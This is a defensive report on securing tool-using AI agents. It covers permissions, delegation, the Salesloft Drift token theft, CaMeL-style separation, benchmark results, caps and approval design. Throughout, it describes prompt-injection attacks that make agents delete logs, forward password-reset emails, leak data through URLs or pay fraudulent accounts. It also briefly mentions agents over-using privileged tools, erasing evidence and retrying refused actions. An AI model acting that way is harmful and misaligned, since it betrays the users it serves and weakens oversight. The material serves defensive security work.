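| Request | User may do it | Agent may do it | Task needs it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary user asks for a patch on their own laptop | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| An ordinary user asks for the patch on every device | No | Yes | Yes | Refused |
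| An ordinary user asks the agent to delete the firewall logs | No | Yes | No | Refused |
| A firewall administrator's patching job includes deleting the logs | Yes | Yes | No | Refused |
| The payroll manager asks the agent to open the payroll files | Yes | No | No | Refused |

The agent in the original scenario was a confused deputy because the company's software checked only the agent's rights. Checking the user's rights as well would have stopped the deletion. In the fourth row, the software also has to check what the task needs, because the administrator may delete logs but a patching job gives no reason to. Without that check, hidden text in a patch's release notes could get the agent to delete the logs on the administrator's authority.

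The rule is harder to apply when nobody made a request. Most of the invoice agent's work starts when an email arrives. Treating the supplier as the user would block every payment, because a supplier has no right to release payments. The company therefore has to run these jobs under the authority of somebody in accounts. That person may well have the right to change bank details, in which case limiting the agent to the user's rights won't block a fraudulent change. The company then has to block it by restricting the agent's own rights and giving it only the access the task needs.

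The company must decide which permissions the task needs before the model reads the email. If the model writes the list itself, an attacker's text can add to it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that a manipulated prompt may lead to a request for broader permissions than the user intended. The company can avoid this by agreeing a short list for "process an invoice" with the finance team and enforcing it with ordinary software, but this makes the agent less flexible.

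The same paper argues that least privilege has to apply at several levels. An engineer should limit which tools the agent can see, when it may use each one, what each call may contain, how much data comes back, and what the agent may pass to a sub-agent. For payments, the contents of the call matter most, because permission to "make payments" is far wider than permission to pay one invoice to the account already on file.

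Experiments suggest that giving an agent broad access and instructing it to use as little as possible works poorly, although it takes less effort than restricting access. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested whether agents choose a more powerful tool when a weaker one would do the job. Mainstream agents commonly chose the more powerful tool across eight kinds of work, and did so more often after a tool failed temporarily. Instructions in the prompt gave only limited protection in those cases. Extra training helped substantially, but a company that can't train the agent can still hide the more powerful tool from it.

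Attackers make the problem worse. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested four models on 100 harmless requests, adding five injected instructions to each request one at a time, for 500 attacks per model in each of two set-ups. On average, 90.55% of attacks succeeded against agents that decided each step as they went, and 79.05% against agents that made a plan first. These rates are a poor forecast for a new product, because they are much higher than those for the best recent models and the test included the older Deepseek-v3. But the more capable models in the test tended to be easier to misuse, because they followed complicated instructions better, so a company should not assume a more capable model will need fewer restrictions.

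### Old approvals and borrowed authority

A user's permissions can change after the software checks them. Suppose a clerk starts a batch of payments on Monday and moves to another department on Tuesday. If the software checked the clerk's permissions only when the batch began, the agent will still be paying invoices on Wednesday under authority the clerk no longer has. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners therefore recommend that a central policy service verify identity and authorisation for every request, and that agents provide fresh cryptographic proof of identity before each privileged call.

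Approvals should also be specific. "Approved" might mean this payment, all payments to this supplier or everything the agent does today, and an attacker will benefit from the widest reading. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol that ties the user's approval to a standard description of the operation, so approval for a £3,900 invoice can't be used for a £39,000 one.

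Several copies of an agent that draw on the same allowance can overspend it even if each action is checked separately. If £10,000 remains and two copies each check the balance before either pays £8,000, both checks pass and the company spends £16,000. The protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves the money in one indivisible step before it issues a single-use credential, so the second request would fail. It applies the same record of authority to human delegates and agents, which should make contradictions between the two easier to spot.

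An agent must not be able to widen its own rights, because the agent, or somebody manipulating it, could then remove any other limit. It could widen them directly by editing its own entry in the register, or indirectly by creating accounts, changing the policy service's settings or approving its own access requests. The engineer should look for these routes on the system map, and alerts on privilege changes can help catch any that remain.

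Access can also spread when an agent delegates to other agents. Suppose the invoice agent asks a sub-agent to summarise a long contract. If it passes on its own token, the sub-agent can also make payments, and hidden text in the contract may cause it to do so. The sub-agent should instead receive a token that only lets it read that contract and expires after perhaps ten minutes. The agencies want organisations to allow delegation only with approval, an explicit expiry time and a record of who granted what. OIDC-A also requires the receiving system to check the whole chain of delegation.

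If a grant has no expiry time, somebody has to remember to withdraw it, and withdrawing one grant may not end the agent's access. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a scheme in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent chain of permission remains valid. This suits departments that share an agent, since one can withdraw its permission without disrupting the other. But in an emergency the responder has to find and revoke every chain, so the register should list them all.

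### How the procurement agent accumulated power

The Five Eyes procurement scenario shows how an agent can gain power without gaining new access rights. The organisation makes only one mistake, which is to give the agent too much access at deployment to avoid slowing work down. The agent's power then keeps growing because other agents act on its outputs without checking them. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in its workflow can therefore mislead those agents, as well as change contracts and approve payments.

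A later review of only the agent's account would probably have missed this. The organisation had probably also rated the tool as low-risk based on its function, even though a tool that runs under the agent's identity is as dangerous as the agent.

Several controls could have interrupted this sequence. If the tool had used its own narrow credential, the attacker would have gained only the tool's access. If the other agents had checked whose authority lay behind each request, they would not have acted on the procurement agent's approval alone. The overlap rule would have blocked requests made on behalf of users who had no right to approve payments. None of these controls depends on detecting the attacker, which would be difficult because the logs in the scenario look legitimate.

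### The Salesloft Drift token theft

The procurement scenario is invented, but in August 2025 thieves used an AI chat agent's credentials to copy data from many real companies. The agent, Drift, was a product of the sales software company Salesloft, and it let visitors to a company's website contact that company. Many companies using Drift connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their customer records. Drift stored the OAuth tokens that these connections relied on.

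The intruders had access to Salesloft's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June. CyberScoop's *Salesloft Drift security incident started with undetected GitHub access* reports that they then entered Drift's cloud environment and took the tokens, although Salesloft had not explained how they did either. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from Salesforce to between 8 and 18 August. The thieves searched the stolen data for passwords and for keys to other cloud services. They also used tokens for Drift's email connection to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

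Estimates of the scale differ. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, while Salesforce said a "small number of customers" were affected. A later article from The Hacker News (2025) reported that 22 companies had confirmed an impact. The figure of 700 probably includes companies that were exposed but lost nothing, and the figure of 22 excludes any that did not disclose an impact. Hundreds of victims seems the safest description, and CyberScoop and one of the victims, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, use it.

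According to Cloudflare's (2025) timeline, the thief first logged in on 12 August, studied the system over several days, and copied the text of Cloudflare's support cases in three minutes and 22 seconds on 17 August. Salesloft revoked the connections on 20 August, and Cloudflare learned of the theft on 23 August. Cloudflare searched the stolen text and found 104 of its own API tokens, which give programs access to its services. It replaced them all and found no sign that anyone had misused them.

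These times suggest how much short-lived credentials can help. Cloudflare now replaces the secrets for its outside services every week. If it had done so before the theft, a token first used by the thief at a random point in the week would have had about a one-in-three chance of still working four and a half days later, when the copying took place. A one-hour token would have interrupted the preparation, but a thief who was already prepared would still have had ample time for a three-minute theft.

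Expiry also helps less if the thief can renew the token. The stolen credentials included refresh tokens, which an application uses to get new access tokens without asking the user again. Cloudflare therefore also recommends accepting connections only from expected network addresses and binding each session to its legitimate holder. A tool that helps visitors make contact probably did not need to read every old support case, and narrower access would have limited the loss.

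The theft is strong evidence that a threat model should include stolen agent credentials, even if the AI model is perfectly reliable. Nobody needed to manipulate Drift's model, and the same thing could have happened to any popular program that stored its customers' tokens, so the theft is not evidence that AI agents misbehave.

A smaller case shows how a company can be exposed through an agent it never chose. Context AI sold an office suite whose agents could act in a user's other applications. Its *Security Update* (2026) reports that an intruder probably took some users' OAuth tokens and appears to have used one to enter the Google Workspace of Vercel, a web hosting company. Vercel was not a customer, but at least one of its employees had signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, which Vercel's settings apparently permitted. According to Trend Micro, the intrusion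 exposed settings from some Vercel customers' projects, reportedly a limited number. A register of approved agents helps here only if the company also stops employees from connecting unlisted ones.

### The invoice agent's new rights

Suppose the manufacturer set up its invoice agent in a hurry, with permanent keys and whatever access each system offered. Its rights might change like this:

| Resource | Before | After |
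|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Permanent keys | A separate credential for each invoice, which expires within minutes |
| Accounts mailbox | Read everything and write to any address | Read new invoices and reply only to addresses already on file |
| Supplier records | Read and change all of them | Read the record of the supplier on the current invoice |
| Bank details | Change them | No right to change them; can pass a supplier's request to a clerk |
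| Payments | Pay any amount to any account | Pay a recorded invoice to the account on file, within fixed limits |
| Purchasing agent | Ask about any order | Ask about the order on the current invoice |
| Its own notes | Read and write | Unchanged |

Removing the agent's power to change bank details provides most of the protection, but only if the payment tool also stops accepting account numbers from the model. Otherwise, a fraudster can persuade the agent to pay a different account without altering the supplier's record. The tool should accept an invoice number, and the finance system should look up the account.

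With both changes in place, hidden instructions, a false note or a compromised invoice reader can no longer redirect a payment through the agent alone. Someone with a stolen credential could at most pay a genuine invoice early. The openly fraudulent request for new bank details now goes to a clerk, who phones the supplier on a number already on file. Clerks also make mistakes, so some risk remains.

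The measure would cost about £3,000 a year, on the reasonable guesses that suppliers request 300 changes and that each takes a clerk 20 minutes at £30 an hour. The estimated loss from the five threats was £300,000 a year, so the measure pays for itself if it prevents more than 1% of that. If the clerks stopped four-fifths of the thefts, the company would save £240,000. The decision would be the same even if the original estimates were ten times too high.

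The remaining threats account for £44,500 a year, and most involve actions the agent is still allowed to take. It can still pay an invoice twice or split a payment. Limiting the agent to one supplier's record at a time makes it harder for it to reveal another supplier's prices, though the unchanged notes could still contain them.

### Whether narrow rights make agents less useful

Companies buy agents to deal with situations nobody planned for, and restricting an agent's permissions reduces how many of them it can handle. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* accepts that this flexibility is much of an agent's value, and that it tempts developers to grant broad access at the start. The paper recommends judging an access control by the attacks it prevents, how often it refuses legitimate actions, how much work it makes for users and how much delay it adds.

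*PRISM* (2026) gives a rough idea of the trade-off between restricting access and completing tasks. Its method disables tools during trials, measures how much each loss reduces the chance of completing a task, and groups similar tasks into roles with only the tools they need. This suits new agents, which have no record of past access to learn from. The method cut the rights for each role by 78.3% and reduced the blast radius to 15.9% of its size under full access. Agents completed 78.2% of tasks, although some of the rest might have failed with full access too. A company could not accept an invoice agent that failed on more than a fifth of its work, but the result is more encouraging for an agent whose failed tasks go back to a person.

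Removing some permissions also reduces an agent's usefulness more than removing others. The invoice agent loses very little if it can't read unrelated suppliers' records. According to the Frontier Model Forum, some developers offer a "logged out" mode in which an agent works without the user's credentials. That would be enough to compare public prices. A company can start with narrow rights and add one whenever denied access blocks useful work, provided the owner reviews the request and the agent can't approve it itself.

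Permissions that change with each task are harder to manage. The Frontier Model Forum describes "adaptive least privilege", in which an agent receives a permission only when a specific task requires it and loses it immediately afterwards. The Forum considers this promising, especially for riskier deployments, but lists it as an open research question because much of the value of agents lies in recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar every day from the user's inbox.

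A daily task needs the same permission every day, often when the user is busy or asleep. A user who has to grant it each morning will soon click "yes" without reading, but granting it permanently gives the agent a permanent right again. As a compromise, the company can let the user approve the task for, say, three months, and have ordinary software issue a new credential for each run and cancel it when the run ends.

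Keeping a credential active only while the agent is working helps less the longer the agent works. A calendar update that takes five minutes a day leaves a credential active for about 0.3% of the time, so a thief has little opportunity to use it. An invoice agent that works for eight hours has an active credential for a third of the day, and an attacker's email can arrive at any time during those hours. For an agent that is almost always busy, limiting each credential to one invoice will usually protect more than limiting it to one day.

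## Limiting the damage a manipulated agent can do

The manufacturer's invoice agent can no longer change bank details, but it still reads suppliers' emails, replies to them and pays recorded invoices. An attacker's text could make it do any of these things for the wrong reason, and every permission check would pass. An access rule that lets the agent send an email can't determine why the agent is sending it, because the reason lies in the model's input, where the attacker's text is mixed with the company's instructions. The company therefore also needs limits that hold even when the agent is following an attacker's instructions. An engineer can choose these limits by working out what an attacker needs for each kind of harm.

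### The lethal trifecta

To steal data through an agent, an attacker needs private data the agent can read, a way to put text in front of the model, and a route for sending the data out. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) gave this combination its name. An email assistant has all three. In Willison's example, an attacker sends the assistant a friendly message asking it to forward the owner's password-reset emails to an outside address and then delete them. If the assistant complies, the attacker can take over the owner's other accounts, and the owner sees nothing unusual in the inbox.

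The theft fails if any one of the three is missing. The Frontier Model Forum suggests a restriction for each, and all of them make the assistant less useful:

| Restriction | Why the theft fails | What the owner gives up | Harm still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email only from trusted senders | The attacker's message never reaches the model | Help with new contacts | An attacker who takes over a trusted sender's account can send the same message |
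| No access to sensitive email, such as password resets | The assistant can't find the messages the attacker wants | Help with that email | The assistant deletes or leaks other messages |
| Send email only to approved recipients | The messages can't reach the attacker | Replies to strangers | The assistant deletes messages or misleads the owner about them |

Developers usually choose to stop a manipulated agent from sending stolen data out. Willison lists more than a dozen products vulnerable to this kind of theft and notes that the vendors mostly fixed them by blocking the route the data took. But there are many such routes. An agent that can load an image or open a web page can put stolen text in the address it requests, and a link can carry the text out the same way when the user clicks on it. The Frontier Model Forum describes one countermeasure, which stops agents from automatically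 opening any address that is not already publicly indexed.

Users can also assemble the trifecta by accident. The Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools, encourages people to mix tools from different sources. Willison describes a GitHub connector that had all three parts by itself: it could read public comments from anyone, read private code, and publish proposed changes. An engineer who checks tools in pairs, one that reads secrets and one that sends data, will miss this unless they also check who can write to what the agent reads.

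The trifecta is a test for data theft, so an agent that passes it can still be dangerous. An attacker who can reach the model can damage records or misuse money if the agent has the power to do so. For example, an assistant that can't send anything outside the company can still delete a year of email.

### Sandboxes and outgoing traffic

A sandbox is a closed environment in which a program can run without reaching the rest of the computer or network. For an agent that writes code, it might be a virtual machine that holds a copy of the files for one task, has no credentials for anything else, and is deleted when the task ends. If hidden text makes the agent run a malicious program, that program can reach only the copied files.

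The invoice agent doesn't run code, but its invoice reader opens PDFs from strangers, and a PDF can exploit a flaw in the software that opens it. If the reader opened each invoice in a fresh sandbox, an attacker who exploited such a flaw would get one invoice instead of the whole mailbox.

Limits on outgoing traffic restrict where an agent can send data from the sandbox. The safest rule blocks every destination except those on a short list, which for the invoice reader could contain only the invoice agent. If the list includes a popular file-sharing service, an attacker can open an account there and have the agent send stolen files to it.

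Many tools also act outside the sandbox. When an agent sends an email, the network traffic is an ordinary connection to the company's own mail server, whoever the recipient is, so the limit on recipients has to be in the mail tool or the server. Similarly, a false note in the agent's memory outlasts the sandbox if the harness stores it elsewhere and loads it again the next day.

Agents need to be isolated from one another as well as from the network. Otherwise, an attacker who takes over one can move to the next, as in the support-ticket scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners. A sandbox can also fail, as OpenAI's did before the attack on Hugging Face. For a strong model, the engineer should assume the sandbox might fail and check what else would keep the agent from reaching anything valuable.

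### Separating reading from acting

A company can also have one model without tools read strangers' text, and give the tools to a second model that never sees that text. This gives little protection if the first model passes on a prose summary, because the summary can carry the attacker's instructions. The first model should return only values of a fixed type. An attacker can still make it report the wrong invoice amount, but can't fit "forward the contract" into a field that accepts only a number.

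*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) takes the separation further. In its example, an agent has to send an invoice to the person who approves it. Trusted software stores the document and gives the agent a reference number and a short summary with the supplier, amount and due date. The agent proposes sending that reference to the approver. A policy engine authorises the exact request, including the recipient, and a separate program checks that the authorisation is recent and unused before fetching and sending the invoice. If the agent changes the recipient after the authorisation, the program rejects the request.

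In Ma and Schmid's own tests with GPT-4o-mini, a small and fairly old model, 0.64% of attacks succeeded against SecureClaw and 31.48% against an agent with no defence. The share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 70.1% to 60.8% with SecureClaw. Ma and Schmid don't claim that every action the policy permits is what the user wanted. If a policy lets the agent send any invoice to any manager, a manipulated agent can still send the wrong invoice to the wrong manager.

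### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, is the best-known system of this kind. The name stands for "Capabilities for Machine Learning". It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, an earlier proposal by Willison for separating the model that plans from the model that reads. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it works and give an example in which an agent has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him the time of a meeting. Simplified, the plan looks like this:

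```
messages = read_channel("general")
address = extract("Bob's email address", messages)
send_message(address, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

CaMeL produces and runs the plan in five steps:

1. A privileged model receives the user's request, which CaMeL trusts, and descriptions of the tools. It writes the whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, before anyone has read the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It calls the tools itself and never shows their results to the privileged model.
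3. When the program needs to make sense of text, as in the second line, the interpreter calls a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, here an email address.
4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. The address came from the channel, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted, along with anything later derived from it.
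5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs the company's policy for that tool. The policy is a short function that looks at the arguments and their records, then allows or refuses the call.

Suppose a stranger posts a message in the channel telling the agent to forward the private files. Even if the message completely deceives the quarantined model, the program has no line that forwards files, and nothing that model returns can add one. Computer scientists call this property control-flow integrity.

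The stranger could still make the quarantined model return the wrong address, and somebody else would then learn about the meeting. Separation alone doesn't prevent this, so CaMeL also keeps records and checks policies. One policy could block any message to an address from an untrusted source. Another could block a message only when its content is confidential and the recipient has no right to read it. The first policy would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from writing to Bob.

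### Results on AgentDojo

Researchers usually test these defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attack goals in simulated office work, Slack messaging, banking and travel. They hide an attack in something the agent reads and record whether the agent carries it out. They also count how many ordinary tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo so that several agents share each task, and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% when every agent used it. The largest improvement was for GPT-4.1, from 36.1% to 0.5%. They didn't configure any policies, so these figures show what separating planning from reading achieves without policies.

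Policies stop more attacks, but they also stop the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks. With policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack but completed 18 of 48 ordinary runs, about half as many as with policies off. Many banking tasks ask the agent to act on something it reads, such as a bill in a file, and a strict policy blocks the action because the details come from an untrusted source.

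Garby and colleagues also sorted the 144 combinations of task and attack. In 97 of them, the attack needed a step that no plan for the task would contain, so writing the plan first should defeat it without any policy. A deployer can therefore get much of the protection from the separation alone and reserve strict policies for the few tools that could do serious harm.

Even without policies, the separation makes an agent less capable, because the privileged model has to plan without access to the results. On another benchmark, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. This loss will probably keep shrinking as models get better at writing programs, though five models are too few to estimate how fast.

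### What CaMeL leaves open

For the manufacturer, the most important limit is that recording where data came from cannot protect an agent when the user has asked it to follow a document's instructions. One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, and the attack replaces the file's contents with a fraudulent payment request. CaMeL's threat model excludes this case. Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent with a similar defence, and two of 1,296 attacks on it succeeded, both because of this limit.

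An invoice is one such document. CaMeL would stop an invoice from making the agent leak a contract, but not from billing for goods that nobody ordered. To catch that, the finance system has to check the invoice against a purchase order.

The manufacturer may not need CaMeL, since the steps for paying an invoice barely change from day to day. Its engineers could write the program once and use a model only to extract the invoice number and amount. That would give them much of CaMeL's protection without having a model plan the steps. CaMeL makes more sense for an assistant whose requests vary too much to program in advance.

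CaMeL's tracking also has gaps. Garby and colleagues show that a program can reveal a secret by skipping a step, because CaMeL's interpreter marks only the values the program changes. CaMeL also retries failed plans, and an attacker who can see whether each attempt failed could learn a secret piece by piece. Randori runs on a small programming language whose tracking rules the researchers proved sound and checked by computer. It completed about twice as many banking tasks as CaMeL with policies on.

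Other work from 2026 deals with different limits:

| Limit of CaMeL | Successor | Result | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent can paste untrusted text into its instructions to another, which then trusts it | Multi-CaMeL (Peters-Gill and colleagues) keeps instructions and data separate between agents | No successful attacks in the adapted AgentDojo | Each agent still has to plan without seeing the data |
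| It checks policies one call at a time, while the plan is running | CaMeLoT (Nikolaou and colleagues) checks the whole plan before it starts | It can reject a plan that lacks a required approval and ask the model to repair it | It may reject some safe plans |
| It needs tools with clear meanings, such as "send email" | CaMeL-NOVA extends it to agents that click and type on a screen | It keeps up to 57% of leading models' performance | A fake button can still mislead the agent |

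The last row comes from *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). A plan for using a screen has to anticipate every pop-up and failed click, so the paper's plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with about four for AgentDojo tasks. An attacker can't add a branch, but can disguise an advertisement as a cookie notice so that the agent follows a branch meant for closing such notices. Policies help little against this, because the same click could close a notice or open a malicious site.

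### Classifiers and trained resistance

Classifiers and trained resistance are much easier to adopt than CaMeL. A company can put a classifier in front of an existing agent, and trained resistance comes with the model. Neither requires anyone to write policies or decide in advance what the agent may do.

Classifiers work better against fixed attacks than against attacks that adapt to the defence. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on five models against both kinds of attack. PIGuard, a classifier built to detect such attacks, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini but let through 28% of the adaptive ones. It also removed harmless text that the agent needed. PIGuard and another classifier each reduced task completion by between a quarter and a half on every model.

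CaMeL was the most effective defence overall in these tests, but it also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. Some other defences gave less protection but reduced task completion less. Progent, for example, restricts the agent to tool calls that fit the user's request. It lowered task completion by at most seven percentage points and let through 7.7% of the adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Most of the models were small, so the exact rates may not hold for the best current ones.

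How users worded their requests also made a large difference. With PIGuard in place, adaptive attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% of the time when the user let the material the agent read determine the action, for instance by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list. An attacker's text can then pass for another item on the list, with nothing suspicious for a classifier to detect.

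The case for trained resistance has become stronger. Claude Opus 5 withstood every attack in 129 browsing scenarios, and GPT-5.5, without CaMeL, withstood all 949 attacks that Peters-Gill and colleagues tried. The researchers warn against concluding from the GPT-5.5 result that companies need not give up any tasks for security, because stronger attacks that adapt to the model might still succeed. The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

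A model that resists manipulation may be enough for an agent that handles nothing valuable. When a single successful attack would do serious damage, the number of attempts matters as much as the success rate.

### Fifty attempts

Vendors often claim that a filter catches about 95% of attacks. Willison considers that a failing grade in web security, because an attacker who fails can try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

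1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. The table gives the results for other values:

| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 50 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 5% | 40% | 92% | More than 99.9% |

Sending fifty emails costs an attacker almost nothing, and the invoice agent reads 400 a day. Schneier reproduces a single-attempt attack success rate of 0.2% for Claude Opus 5. Even at that rate, an attacker who sent a few hundred emails would have a fair chance of succeeding at least once.

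Real attempts are not independent, probably because some set-ups resist much better than others, so the formula tends to overstate the danger as attempts add up. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives success rates for that older model of 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If the attempts had been independent, the rates would have been about 38% within ten and 99% within 100.

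Added safeguards don't necessarily stop attackers from manipulating an agent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through the screen, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, attackers succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Combining a classifier with a resistant model helps most when they fail on different attacks. If each independently stops 95% of attempts, only 0.25% get past both, and an attacker who tries 50 times has about a 12% chance of succeeding at least once. But text written to look like ordinary business may get past both for the same reason, and then the second defence adds little.

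Repeating an attack doesn't make a deterministic control more likely to fail in this way. If CaMeL's plan has no line that forwards files, every attempt to add one fails. But an attacker who finds a gap in a deterministic control's policy can use it every time.

### Caps, logs and ways to undo

Some attacks will get through any defence, so a company should also limit the damage each one can do. A cap sets a maximum that the agent can't exceed for any reason, whether on money, emails sent per hour or records read per task. An agent that handles one customer at a time has no need to read 10,000 customer records in an afternoon. The system that receives the request should enforce the cap, because a manipulated model can't be trusted to keep count.

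How well a cap limits damage depends on what it counts. A daily total for each supplier stops the agent from evading the limit by splitting payments, but it does not stop an attacker who can use many suppliers. Several copies of an agent must also share one total.

Making an agent's actions reversible limits how long damage lasts. The mail server can keep deleted messages for 30 days in a folder the agent can't empty. The finance system can save every earlier version of a supplier's record and hold each payment for a day before sending it to the bank. These safeguards have to work without the agent's help. The gym's agent could cancel a stranger's place but not restore it, and a hostile agent might refuse to try. None of this helps with stolen data, because a company can't take back information that someone else has already seen or copied.

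An organisation can undo damage only if it knows what happened, and a manipulated agent may try to remove the evidence, as the update agent did. A write-protected log accepts new entries but doesn't let the agent change or delete old ones. The finance system and mail server should write the entries themselves, because an agent's own account of its work may be wrong or incomplete. Each entry should identify the email the agent was handling, so that if the manufacturer discovers a fraudulent email, it can find every payment and note that followed from it.

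### A £5,000 cap on the invoice agent

The value of a cap is easiest to see with the invoice agent before the company restricted its access, when it could still change suppliers' bank details. Hidden instructions were expected to succeed 0.5 times a year and cost £200,000 each time, for an expected annual loss of £100,000.

Suppose the finance system pays no more than £5,000 in total to any account whose details have recently changed, until a clerk has confirmed the change with the supplier. The average payment is £4,000, so most suppliers with a new account would still receive their first payment on time. The expected loss from hidden instructions becomes:

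0.5 × £5,000 = £2,500 a year

The cap removes 97.5% of the expected loss without stopping any attacks. To achieve the same reduction by resisting more attacks, the company would have to cut the attackers' success rate from 5% to 0.125%, which is below even the single-attempt rate for Claude Opus 5. The cap also reduces the worst-case loss. If one gang sends all ten of the year's hostile emails and every one works, the company loses £50,000 instead of £2 million.

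The estimate assumes that the agent can't change the cap or mark an account as confirmed, and that the clerk isn't deceived. It counts only stolen money, not the cost of investigating a theft or the clerks' time. It also assumes that successful attacks stay at 0.5 a year. If the rewards are smaller, some thieves might go elsewhere, or others might attack more often.

The least safe assumption is that the attacker doesn't repeat the theft. An attacker whose text works has good reason to reuse it with another supplier's name. If each success led to thefts of £5,000 from each of 40 suppliers, the loss per success would be £200,000, and the expected loss would return to £100,000 a year.

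A second cap, on the total paid to all recently changed accounts, would slow this down. With 300 changes a year, first payments to these accounts would normally total about £4,800 a day, so a limit of £20,000 a day would seldom delay an honest supplier. A thief could still take £20,000 every working day until somebody noticed. The company would still lose £200,000 if that took ten days, but only £40,000 if somebody noticed on the second day.

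## Choosing which actions a person must approve

Caps limit how much the manufacturer can lose, but they don't show whether an unusual payment makes sense. A person can sometimes tell, so a common recommendation is to have someone approve an agent's important actions before they happen. But each approval takes time, and people who face a long run of harmless requests tend to stop reading them. The manufacturer therefore has to choose which actions a person must approve.

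### Five criteria for requiring approval

The first criterion is reversibility, because approval may be the last chance to stop an action that the company can't undo. An action is reversible if the company could restore the earlier state without the agent's help. Engineers can avoid the need for some approvals by making actions reversible. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests drafts, dry runs and staged steps where the task permits. For example, an email saved as a draft does no harm until somebody sends it.

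An action's value is the largest loss that it and related actions could cause together. If each action were counted separately, an agent could stay below the approval threshold by splitting a payment into smaller ones.

Sensitivity covers confidential data, security settings and other people's interests. The gym's agent did its owner no harm when it cancelled a stranger's place, so a rule based only on harm to the owner would have allowed it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes broader rules for Claude Code, the company's coding agent. By default, Claude Code's automated reviewer blocks actions such as disabling logs or changing jobs the agent didn't create.

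Novelty means the agent is doing something for the first time, such as paying a new supplier or using an unfamiliar tool. Of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 63.6% said they check unexpected requests more carefully, and 76.6% said the same of requests to write, delete or gain privileges.

The last criterion is whether untrusted text influenced the action. Suppliers' emails influence all 250 of the invoice agent's daily payments, so applying this criterion to all of them would require a person to approve every payment. The criterion is more useful if the company applies it only to payments whose details it can't check against its own records, such as a purchase order.

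| Can the company undo it? | Do other criteria apply? | Decision | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Proceed and log | Record an invoice that matches an order |
| Only for a limited time | Yes | Hold it so that a person can review it in time | First payment to a new supplier |
| No | No | Proceed within fixed limits | Confirm receipt to an address on file |
| No | Yes | A person approves it first | Send a supplier a copy of its contract |
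| Either | The task never needs it | Block | Change bank details |
| Unclear | Unclear | Stop and ask | An invoice with no matching order |

An action that fits several rows should get the strictest treatment listed in those rows. The last row follows the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, who want agents to stop and refer uncertain cases to a person by default.

### What the approver needs to see

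Approval requests often show a command without explaining what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 290 reports of agents damaging files and found uninformative requests in 31 of them. In one, the user saw only `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains.

A useful approval request states exactly what the action will do. For the packaging supplier, it might read "Pay £3,900 to the account on file since 2023; this is the third payment this week, for a total of £11,700". It should also name the email that led to the payment and the person whose authority the agent is acting under. The finance system should itself fetch the purchase order and the delivery record as evidence.

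The agent's own summary is poor evidence, because a manipulated agent may repeat the attacker's story. Anthropic designed its automated reviewer to ignore the agent's messages, so that the agent can't persuade it to allow a dangerous action. The reviewer did worse on a test set of overreaching actions when Anthropic tried showing it both those messages and the results of tool calls. The agent could also persuade a human approver, so it seems safer to put the summary last and label it as the agent's.

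Some harm is visible only across several steps, as when the invoice agent leaks a contract through individually permitted actions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes a screen that links a request to the earlier actions it builds on and shows their combined consequence. The agent may also have made assumptions it never mentioned. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tests whether monitoring software can find these assumptions and point the user to the evidence.

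The approver needs more options than yes and no. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand an action back so that a person can change its details, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say whether they are refusing one action or the whole approach. Otherwise an agent may respond to a refusal by trying a slightly different version of the same action.

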